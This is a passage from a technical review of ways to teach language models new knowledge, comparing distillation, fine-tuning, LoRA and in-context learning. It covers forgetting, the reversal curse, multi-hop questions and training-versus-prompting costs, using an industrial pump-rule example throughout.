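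This method still needs questions. Padmanabhan and colleagues avoid writing them by splitting each document, so that the teacher predicts a sentence from all the earlier ones and the student is trained to match those predictions without seeing the earlier sentences. They tested their approach on invented news that contradicted what the models had learned. Among training runs that lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by at most about five points in each of instruction following, mathematics and coding, distillation reached 44.2% on questions about the news, compared with 36.3% for training on the raw text.

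In another variant, *on-policy* distillation, the student writes its own answers without the document and learns from the teacher's predictions for each token in them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with the reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, found that this works poorly for new knowledge. With the reverse divergence, the training signal for a token is proportional to the student's own probability for it, so training hardly changes tokens with very low probability, such as those in a plant's private valve codes. Learning from the student's own text is also a problem because, if the correct code is ABCD and the student starts with X, the rest of that answer teaches it how to continue from X rather than from A.

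They also compared targets on questions about scientific papers, scoring answers by how well their words overlapped with a reference answer:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| No training, no document | 0.148 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 |
| Distillation on fixed teacher answers | 0.442 |
| SFT on teacher answers | 0.485 |
| Their own mixed method | 0.558 |
| No training, document in the prompt | 0.764 |

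On Qwen3-8B, distillation on fixed answers scored 0.409 and SFT scored 0.373, so these results don't show that either method is better in general. The ranking may also depend on what researchers measure. In the experiment with twenty successive facts, O'Neill and colleagues found that SFT on varied examples preserved earlier facts better than on-policy distillation, which in turn did better than distillation on fixed answers.

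### Retention after different training tasks

The input of a training pair also affects what the weights have to store. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) turned the same 126 facts about recent events into four kinds of exercise, fine-tuned models on one kind at a time, and then tested them with newly worded questions about the facts.

| Training task | Fact already in the input? | Average share of questions answered correctly |
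|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | No | 48% |
| Filling in a blank | No | 32% |
| Converting the fact to JSON, a structured data format | Yes | 20% |
| Translating the fact from French into English | Yes | 17% |

The paper gives 48% as the average, although the five models in its main table average 53%. The gains from translation were small for some models. Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights answered 16% of the questions before any training and 22% afterwards.

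Jan and colleagues explain the pattern by the depth of "cognitive engagement" that each task requires. A simpler explanation may be that a model can lower the SFT loss on a translation task by using the French sentence in the prompt, without storing the fact. To answer a question or fill in a blank, it has to get the missing information from its weights. Question answering also had the advantage of resembling the test. An engineer who puts the full pump rule in every training input may therefore get a model that is better at applying a rule given in the prompt but still cannot recall the rule when the prompt leaves it out.

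Larger models retained more, but the gap between training on question answering and training on translation remained. From the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to the 72-billion-weight version, the share retained rose from 38% to 72% after question answering and from 13% to 34% after translation. On broader questions, the five models trained on question answering got only 21–30% right. Some of those questions required knowledge beyond the injected fact, such as which teams had narrowly lost the last few cricket World Cup finals, so the drop doesn't only reflect poor use of the new knowledge.

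### Why the wording has to vary

Training a model on a single statement of a fact is a poor way to teach it. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li reported in 2023 that varied rewordings of a fact let models do more than recall it. In the same year, Ovadia and colleagues trained three models of 7 billion weights on Wikipedia passages about events after the models' original training. Training on the plain passages raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 48.1% to 50.4%, and lowered Llama 2's from 35.3% to 21.9%. With ten paraphrases of each passage, Mistral 7B reached 58.8% and Llama 2 reached 39.2%.

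A plant's manuals are a small collection, so *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, by Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), is especially relevant. They trained Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles and tested it with 468 questions. Training on the articles alone produced a modest gain, but accuracy kept rising as they added 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 synthetic versions of each article. Asking for a mix of simple, clear and terse versions and sets of questions and answers worked better than repeatedly asking for a paraphrase. Part of that advantage may come from generated questions that resembled the test. For plain paraphrases, Llama 2's own versions worked as well as GPT-4o's, so a plant may not need to send its manuals to an outside model.

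O'Neill and colleagues replaced their repeated statement with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions, consequences and contrasts with ordinary knowledge. The gap between lenient and strict accuracy shrank from 26–28 points to 3 or 4. It was also only 5.4 points when the examples just restated the fact or asked for it, so narrowing the gap did not require worked applications. One explanation, suggested by the pump calculation, is that a training step helps with other questions only to the extent that their hidden states overlap with those in training, and varied wordings cover more of the ways an operator might ask.

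Rewording the material cannot supply a missing case, such as the filter change. Augmented fine-tuning also adds inferences that a model has drawn from the material.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A single weight matrix in a mid-sized model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps that matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to W:

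$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{4096 \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times 4096}$$

When the rank r is 16, as in the experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues and most of those by O'Neill and colleagues, A and B contain 65,536 weights each. Together, these 131,072 trained weights equal 0.78% of the number in the original matrix. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the engineer can add BA to W permanently, or store it separately and load it only for pump questions.

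The rank limits how many independent changes the update can make. At rank 16, A can pick out only 16 directions in the matrix's input, and B can write to only 16 directions in its output. The single step on the 7.2 bar question made a rank-1 change to the last layer, because it multiplied one column of score changes by one row of hidden-state values. A rank-16 update can easily represent a change like that, but thousands of unrelated rules would have to share the same 16 directions.

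LoRA often learns somewhat less than full fine-tuning but does less damage to the model's existing abilities. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the contradictory news, full fine-tuning reached 40.9% on the news questions and LoRA 35.6%. The model's mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 with full fine-tuning, but only to 43.5 with LoRA. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B learned the news equally well either way. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples worked better than repeated ones with both methods, so a plant whose model recites rules without using them should probably rewrite its training data before switching methods.

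### Forgetting, and the cost of changing known facts

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by further training. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MMKU-Bench*, tested whether it depends on the kind of fact trained in. They used two models that handle images and text, released in December 2024 and January 2025. For the "updated" facts, they took questions that both models answered correctly and had GPT-4o invent different answers. The "unknown" facts concerned entities that had been added to Wikipedia between February and November 2025. After full fine-tuning, the models scored as follows on general tests:

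| Model and test | Original model | After unknown facts | After updated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, general image questions (MME) | 1,688 | 1,091 | 499 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, following instructions (MIA-Bench) | 81.8 | 72.7 | 62.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, visual mathematics (MathVista) | 68.9 | 59.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general image questions (MME) | 1,692 | 1,163 | 394 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, following instructions (MIA-Bench) | 80.4 | 69.3 | 56.7 |
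| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual mathematics (MathVista) | 69.1 | 58.7 | 47.4 |

With full fine-tuning, updating known facts did more damage than teaching unknown ones in every comparison. LoRA showed the same pattern on most tests, but InternVL2.5 read text in images better after LoRA training on updated facts than on unknown ones. LoRA also sometimes did more damage than full fine-tuning. On MMBench, another general test, Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.2 before training on the updated facts, 30.3 after full fine-tuning and 9.1 after LoRA.

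Fu and colleagues attribute the extra damage to conflict between new and stored knowledge, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The updated facts were false and mostly about things like plants and birds, while the unknown facts were true and mostly about celebrities. The models also learned more of the updated facts. After full fine-tuning, InternVL2.5 correctly answered 35% of the questions about them, compared with 17% for the unknown facts, so its weights may simply have changed more.

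The text-only experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest the same. Full fine-tuning on the contradictory news lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 80.7 to 65.8, but training on specialised biomedical documents lowered it only to 75.2. The paper acknowledges that the two collections also differ in other ways. The greatest losses were in instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that had improved most in the training after pretraining. A plant that changes its limit from 6 to 5 bar therefore has reason to worry about the model's other skills as well as whether it still answers "6".

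Later updates can also damage earlier ones. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts in succession using repeated statements, it answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46% when they used varied examples throughout. Switching ten later facts from repeated to varied examples improved accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing how they trained the earlier fact made no clear difference. Varied examples may help partly because they changed the weights less overall. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions still fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

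Some of the lost knowledge is still in the weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose details overlapped with only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and later declined slowly. They trace the collapse to the kind of overlap in the pump calculation. Because all the facts share some structure, the early training steps push every hidden state in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts without erasing them, and the push partly reverses once the model has learned the new ones. Changes specific to individual facts build up more slowly and cause the lasting loss.

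Training a model only on cases with the answer "open the bypass" could similarly push it towards giving that answer to questions about quite different equipment. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the false answers that can follow training on facts new to the model as a form of forgetting. One partial remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that replay lessened the early collapse and helped to restore the damaged knowledge. For the pump model, that would mean including questions about other equipment and procedures in every later round of training, and retesting the model on them afterwards.

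## What makes a comparison of the two methods fair

Published comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning contradict each other. Fine-tuning did clearly better in a 2022 paper, there was little difference in a 2023 paper, and in-context learning did clearly better in a 2024 paper. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the tests. Some gave the two methods different models or different numbers of examples, or stopped training too early. Others used public test questions that a model may have seen in pretraining, or compared scores that mean different things for the two methods.

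### Three studies that disagree

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compared one fine-tuned model with other models that were prompted. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) and *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same models.

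| | Liu and colleagues | Mosbach and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fine-tuned models | 11 billion | 125 million to 30 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Weights, prompted models | Up to 175 billion | The same | The same |
| Examples for fine-tuning | 20 to 70 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Examples in the prompt | 20 to 70 | 16 | Up to 32 |
| Passes through the training examples | Roughly 200 | 40 | 1 |
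| Better method | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning or neither | In-context learning on three of four tasks |

In the 2022 study, T0 reached a median accuracy of 72.4% across nine datasets after fine-tuning, while GPT-3, about 16 times larger, reached 66.6% with examples in its prompt. GPT-3 had the advantage of size, but T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of tasks, and it scored 66.9% with no examples before the new training. The new training therefore added 5.5 points to a model that already matched GPT-3. Running both methods on T0 would not have been fair either, because T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than without them.

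*Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion the same year. It also used different models for the two methods. Ghosh, Das and colleagues point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that the prompted models were larger than the fine-tuned ones.

Mosbach and colleagues removed that difference by using seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers also tested the models on trick sentences written to catch any that rely on shared words. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary test questions. The main results on the trick sentences favoured fine-tuning, but the researchers had picked the version from each training run that did best on those same sentences. When they picked versions by their scores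 on ordinary questions instead, fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion weights, and the methods were within 2 points of each other at 30 billion. They also showed that 50 solved trick cases are enough to pick a good version, but an engineer with only 16 examples doesn't have 50 more.

Yin and colleagues designed tasks with a hidden shortcut. For example, in (6 − 1) + (6 − 6) × (−10 + 1 + 2 + 13), the second bracket is zero, so a model that uses the pattern can skip most of the sum. In-context learning beat full fine-tuning for all seven models on code reading, Boolean logic and questions about which cities are connected. On arithmetic, fine-tuning won by 21 to 40 points for four of the seven models, an advantage that Yin and colleagues call slight in their text.

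Fine-tuning used at least 50 times as many examples as in-context learning in that study, but made only one pass through them, in about 200 updates. This was probably too little training, since Qwen1.5-7B's score on Boolean logic fell from 71.9% to 41.7%. The paper reports that accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates, but the training schedule made the updates steadily smaller after the first 20, so the plateau is weak evidence that more passes would not have helped.

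### A score that means the same for both methods

Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison: a precisely defined task, equal resources, and a score that is comparable across the two methods. The third is the least obvious, because the probability a model gives the correct answer can be misleading on its own. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the correct pump order at 7.2 bar a probability of 60% and the wrong order 35%. The same model with examples in its prompt gives the correct order 50% and the wrong order only 5%, and spreads the rest over other wordings of the correct order. The prompted model applies the rule more reliably, and fine-tuning may only have taught the exact phrasing.

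Their test therefore compares the loss on valid strings with the loss on invalid ones, under the same method. The score is the AUC, short for area under the curve, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen valid string s has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid string s′:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a method raised the loss of every string by the same amount, the AUC would not change.

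Ghosh and colleagues criticise the 2023 study for lacking such a score, but this seems too harsh because the study also made a comparison within one method. It counted an answer as correct when the right label was more probable than the wrong one. The criticism fits the 2024 study better, in which a fine-tuned model scored 0.1% on true-or-false questions from a new distribution. Random guessing would score about 50%. A score as low as 0.1% suggests that most answers were in an unusable form, so it is weak evidence of whether the model had found the pattern.

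Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, disagree that loss is unsuitable. They measure how much each method improves on the original model's probability for the correct answer, in bits:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{method}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}$$

If the original model gives the right pump action a probability of 20%, a prompt that raises this to 80% gains 2 bits, and training that raises it to 90% gains 2.17. These gains are comparable because both are measured from the same 20%. They include anything a method teaches about the format of answers, which the paper's theory separates out as "prior repair". The gain is a reasonable score for someone who needs the exact answer, but a poor test of whether the model has learned the rule. In 64,000 trials that used held-out queries to choose between prompted and fine-tuned GPT-2, the paper's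 statistical test picked the better one 97% of the time. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this supports the measuring method more than any conclusion about current models.

### Learning an invented language

Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages to make sure the models had not seen the test material in pretraining. Each language is a set of strings that a grammar can produce, with a probability for each choice the grammar allows. In one language, one kind of segment can consist of "3 1" or "1 2 3", then "9 8 7" or "8 7", then "6 5" or "6 4 5". So "3 1 8 7 6 5" is valid, but "2 1 8 7 6 5" is not. Higher rules combine such segments into strings averaging about 50 digits. The researchers made six languages from two grammars and three sets of symbols: digits, letters, and tokens that hardly occur in pretraining text.

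The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 training strings, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, with no instructions. It then had to distinguish 1,024 new valid strings from strings with a single token added, deleted or replaced. For fine-tuning, the researchers took the best result from up to 50 passes. For in-context learning, they took the best result from showing the examples 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, although repeating them only made the results worse. They ran each experiment three times with different training strings.

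The median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3, so the single pass in the 2024 study would probably have undertrained all three families.

On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Every model passed an AUC of 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in only a few models, including Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving with longer prompts before their context windows were full.

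In-context learning also depended much more on the model than fine-tuning did. With up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's context window, the family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Neither size nor age predicted the result well. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model did better than its 12-billion-weight one, and Llama 2 7B did better than the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

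Changing the tokens while keeping the grammar also changed Qwen2.5-7B's results, more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, and in-context learning did worst with rarely seen tokens. A plant's equipment codes may also be unusual strings, but most would split into common letters and digits, so the effect on them could be smaller.

The lead disappeared when the test language differed from the training language by between one and five grammar rules, for example when the block "1 2 3" became "1 3 2". Both methods did well only when a single rule had changed. The paper recommends in-context learning for such cases because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. That may be a good reason, but the two methods scored about equally well.

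The two methods also did not tie in ordinary language. On MNLI, a public dataset from 2018 about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning was better both on the kinds of text used in training and on other kinds. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the boundary between kinds of text is too vague for a proper test, and that some models may have been pretrained on the dataset. As evidence of such pretraining, they cite Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024, which did much better than the other models under both methods, but it may simply be a better model. Either way, the result for invented languages is a poor basis for predicting how a fine-tuned model will handle unfamiliar situations described in English.

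### What an artificial grammar leaves out

The features that make the grammar test a clean comparison also make it unlike operational work. Its strings have no meaning, so what a model already knows about pumps and pressure can neither help nor mislead it. There are no facts to recall and no exceptions that depend on a situation, such as a filter change. The model never has to choose an action, only to assign higher probability to valid strings than to invalid ones. A model could do this almost perfectly and still write an invalid string when asked for a valid one.

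The models in this study were also given only examples and had to infer the grammar from them, whereas an engineer can write a rule such as "never open the bypass" in the prompt. The result is therefore about learning a pattern from examples, which is one of the harder uses of a prompt. Data-matched tests of reversed facts and syllogisms are closer to operational questions.

The choice of models and training methods also limits how far the result generalises. Ghosh and colleagues used full fine-tuning, did not use LoRA, and did little searching for the best training settings. None of the models was instruction-tuned or had more than 13 billion weights. The researchers expect larger models to improve under both methods but did not test this.

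### Equal data and equal computation

Giving both methods the same examples makes the data equal, but not the computation. Fine-tuning processes the examples many times before the first query. In-context learning needs no training, but it processes the examples again with every query unless the system stores the results.

A standard estimate, which Liu and colleagues use, is that a model with P weights needs about 2P arithmetic operations to process a token and 6P to train on one. Suppose the examples contain D tokens and training makes E passes through them. Training then costs 6PED operations, and putting the same examples in the prompt adds 2PD to every query. The two costs are equal after n queries, where

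$$n = \frac{6PED}{2PD} = 3E$$

The ratio of training computation to query computation does not depend on the size of the model or the number of examples. One training pass over the examples takes as much computation as 3 queries with the examples in the prompt, so 50 passes take as much as 150 queries. If nothing is stored between queries, scoring 1,024 test strings with the examples in the prompt therefore takes more computation than 50 training passes. Which method takes less computation depends on how many queries the researcher counts.

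The estimate also helps interpret the 2022 figures from Liu and colleagues, who report that training T0 took about as much computation as 20 queries to GPT-3. That number is low mostly because GPT-3 uses much more computation per token than T0. If T0 itself had processed the examples in its prompt, the same arithmetic gives about 615 queries. Their fine-tuned model also used over 1,000 times less computation per query than GPT-3, which is a factor of about 40 from the shorter prompt multiplied by about 32 from the model's lower computation per token.

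"Equal data" can mean the same number of examples or the same number of tokens. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) compares prompts with the same number of tokens, which can hold either a few long examples or many short ones. The balance between the number of examples and their length affected accuracy on question answering. Comparisons based on the two definitions may therefore give different results.

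### When training pays for itself

For a plant, the more useful calculation is in money. Let F be the one-off cost of training, k the number of extra tokens in the prompt, and p the price per input token. If the fine-tuned model charges the same per token as the prompted one, training pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{F}{k\,p}$$

queries. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, and $3 per million input tokens for the fine-tuned version. OpenAI has deprecated that model, so the prices serve only as an illustration. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 training pairs of 100 tokens each and pays for three passes. That is 300,000 tokens, or $7.50. If the alternative is a prompt with 2,000 tokens of rules and examples, it adds $0.006 to each query. The break-even point is 1,250 queries.

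With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate results for the unchanging part of a prompt and charges less to reuse them. At the same list's cached-input price of $0.75 per million tokens, the prompt adds $0.0015 per query, and the break-even point rises to 5,000 queries.

That figure assumes that the stored results are always available. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, storing tokens for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading them back costs 0.1 times that price on most models and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. If m queries arrive during each storage period and r is the relative price of a read, the prompt tokens cost on average

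$$a = \frac{1.25 + (m-1)\,r}{m}$$

times the normal price, and the break-even point becomes F/(akp). Applying these multipliers to the earlier example gives:

| Caching and traffic | Relative price of prompt tokens | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 1 | 1,250 queries |
| 1 query per storage period | 1.25 | 1,000 queries |
| 10 queries per period, r = 0.1 | 0.215 | About 5,800 queries |
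| 100 queries per period, r = 0.1 | 0.112 | About 11,200 queries |
| 100 queries per period, r = 0.025 | 0.037 | About 33,600 queries |

If operators ask about the pump once an hour, five-minute caching makes the prompt more expensive. On a busy help desk, caching can lower the prompt's cost enough that fine-tuning is hard to justify on cost alone.

Examples still add computation when they are cached. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that each new token must attend to all the cached ones, and with hundreds of examples this attention dominates the computation. The cache also takes up memory. Liu and colleagues calculate that 32 examples of 512 tokens each would need 144 gigabytes in GPT-3.

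The price of the fine-tuned model can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose it charged $1 more per million input tokens and $4 more per million output tokens than the original. A 100-token question with a 500-token answer would cost $0.0021 more, which is above the $0.0015 for the cached prompt, so training would never pay for itself. Training can pay for itself when a small fine-tuned model replaces a large prompted one. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), a comparison on Maltese-language tasks, the fine-tuned models were much smaller and so needed orders of magnitude less computation per query, and the initial cost of training mattered less as queries accumulated.

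These sums exclude the cost of writing and checking 1,000 training pairs, which could easily exceed $7.50. Each rule change that requires new training also restarts the count of queries needed to recover the training cost. A plant that revises its procedures every month and handles 1,000 queries between revisions would not recover that cost even without caching.

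## Using injected facts and documents to answer new questions

Operators rarely phrase questions the way the manual does. They may ask about a fact in the reverse direction, or need to combine two facts from different chapters, and a model that has only memorised sentences can't answer these questions. When researchers gave models the same invented facts in the prompt or in training, the models usually answered such questions better with the facts in the prompt, although training on written-out inferences removed most of the difference. With whole documents, performance also depends on whether the document containing the answer has already been identified.

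### Facts learned in one direction

If a plant fine-tunes a model on the sentence "BV-12 is the bypass valve of pump 7", the model may answer "What is BV-12?" but fail on "Which valve is the bypass of pump 7?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. When training put the description before the name, the largest model named the right person in 96.7% of new questions that gave the description, but its accuracy was 0.1% when the question gave the name and asked for the description. When training put the name first, the model did just as badly at naming the person from the description, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Changing the model's size, adding paraphrases and including other facts in both orders did not help.

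The loss function shows why. For a training sentence "A is B", it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{A}) - \log p(\text{is B} \mid \text{A})$$

Training raises the probability of B after A, but the training loss has no term for the probability of A after B. A consistent reasoner could work out the second probability with Bayes' theorem, but the model computes each one separately from its weights, and training doesn't force the two to agree.

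In an experiment that comes close to operating rules, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question first, but below 7% when it put the answer first, as in "Answer with X when you see Y". If the same holds for operating rules, a plant that trains a model on its manuals should prefer "If the pressure exceeds 6 bar, open the bypass first" to "Open the bypass first if the pressure exceeds 6 bar", because operators will start from the pressure.

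The reversal curse mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt, and even 2023 models could reverse facts given there. For training, the obvious remedy is to supply both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. These methods worked only when the model had been trained to predict the name that the later question asked for. The models also seemed to store the two directions separately, so even the successful ones may not have learned a single fact that they could use in both directions.

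### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Berglund and colleagues mentioned the in-context result only briefly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) examined it in a controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same training material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then compared the probabilities it gave to several answer options that were not listed in the prompt.

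On the celebrity facts, the model's score was near perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt and near zero after plain fine-tuning. Each question offered the correct name and three wrong ones, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favoured names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. Its low score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to link the question to the correct name.

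The researchers also built datasets from nonsense words, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. The largest began with a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. They replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, the articles might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. There were four kinds of test question:

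| Test | Example or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A trained fact in new words, in the same direction | In-context learning somewhat better than plain fine-tuning |
| Reversal | From "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | In-context learning clearly better |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | In-context learning clearly better |
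| Held-out category | The articles give only the category's parent, and the model must infer the rest | Hard for both, with a minimal gain from in-context learning |

Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than on the celebrity facts, and scored above chance, probably because the model could reach the reversed fact through other statements in its training data. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" can get to "eagles are a type of bird" by association if it has also learned that eagles have wings. A plant's documents overlap in a similar way, so fine-tuning on them would probably handle reversals better than the near-zero celebrity result suggests.

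In a separate test on 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning produced some correct conclusions, but in-context learning did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association is enough to get from "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" to "All X include Z". The same association gives wrong answers for most other forms, such as those where "some" replaces "all".

In-context learning also had weaknesses. Its lead over fine-tuning was smaller on a set of 100 nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Its score on the celebrity dataset dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense. They suspect that a model makes poorer use of a long prompt full of unfamiliar words, which would matter to a plant whose manuals are full of equipment codes. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the material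 in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning.

In-context learning and fine-tuning also did not always use the same amount of data. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts made the model's answers worse. The documents repeated many facts, so the loss of information may have been small. Any loss would have put in-context learning at a disadvantage, but it still performed better. A more serious limit is that every result comes from one model family, which answered without writing out any reasoning.

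### Augmented fine-tuning

If a model can draw an inference while the facts are in its prompt, the developer can have it write the inference down and then train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. A prompted model rewrites each sentence on its own, including in reverse. From "trillips are taller than zax" it produces "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. The model receives the full training set and one target document, and writes out whatever follows from the document in combination with the rest.
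3. The researchers add these texts to the original material and split the documents into sentences, each a separate training example.
4. They fine-tune the model on the enlarged set.

For the pump, the first step could produce "During a filter change, the bypass stays closed even at 7 bar". The second could combine the rule with a maintenance schedule. If the schedule puts pump 7's filter change at eight on Mondays, nobody should open that pump's bypass then. But neither step can recover an exception missing from the material, and a model asked for more consequences might invent a false one.

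Augmented fine-tuning scored about as high as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many of the other tests. It even improved answers to rephrased questions about trained facts. Every kind of augmentation helped, and augmentation that worked through the whole dataset generally helped most, but the differences between kinds were modest.

Fine-tuning on augmented data can match in-context learning because the reversed sentence is now a training target, which is the condition that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified. It can beat in-context learning because augmentation used more computation. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini had to find the relevant statements and combine them while scoring a single answer. During augmentation, it could focus on one document and write out its reasoning at length, so the fine-tuned model only had to recall a conclusion. A current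 reasoning model with the documents in its prompt might therefore do as well as the fine-tuned model.

When a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, which is already in its input. Splitting the documents removes this shortcut, the same one that made translation a poor training task. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made the results worse.

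The second step takes a lot of compute because it puts all N documents in the prompt N times. Compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of documents, unless the system caches the shared text. *SPA* (2026) describes a simpler version in which a model repeatedly rewrites the source material using seven fixed prompts, one of which asks for direct and indirect consequences. It presents this as a baseline that can outperform more elaborate methods when the synthetic collection is large enough.

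Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on an invented mathematical procedure and found a broadly similar pattern.

### Questions that join two facts

Answering a multi-hop question requires using two or more facts in succession. For example, if one document states that pump 7 is type K and another states that type K pumps have a pressure limit of 5 bar, then asking for pump 7's pressure limit is a two-hop question, with the pump's type as the bridge between the two facts.

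Fine-tuned models can often recall two injected facts but fail to answer a question that requires combining them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports tests on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The models recalled 98–100% of the injected facts, but with at least 100 facts injected, they correctly answered only 8–18% of the questions that required combining them. Increasing the number of facts to 10,000 made little difference.

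Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the problem to which of the model's layers fine-tuning changes. To answer a question about pump 7, the model must work out "type K" in its middle layers, where the second step can use it to find the limit. Fine-tuning instead changes layers near the output, which helps the model output "type K" but comes too late for the second step. When Shi copied the model's own representation of the correct intermediate answer into the middle layers, performance on the second step largely recovered. A training method that writes facts into those layers let models chain new facts more often than they chained facts they already knew. Shi also found that models trained with an earlier method, which used synthetic reasoning, chained facts no better than models given plain fine-tuning.

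That last finding is consistent with the success of augmented fine-tuning, because an augmented dataset can contain the sentence "Pump 7 has a limit of 5 bar", which turns the two-hop question into a one-hop question. The model may still be unable to combine facts that the dataset doesn't already combine. Relatedly, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that the context in which a model learns a fact affects which later requests will retrieve it.

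Large recent models have the same difficulty with facts from pretraining. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning modes off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. From memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they knew every individual fact. At six hops, even with the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the other two models were at chance. With reasoning on, a model can write down "pump 7 is type K" and then read it back, which puts the bridge in the prompt. Results with reasoning off are therefore a poor guide to what these models can do with it on.

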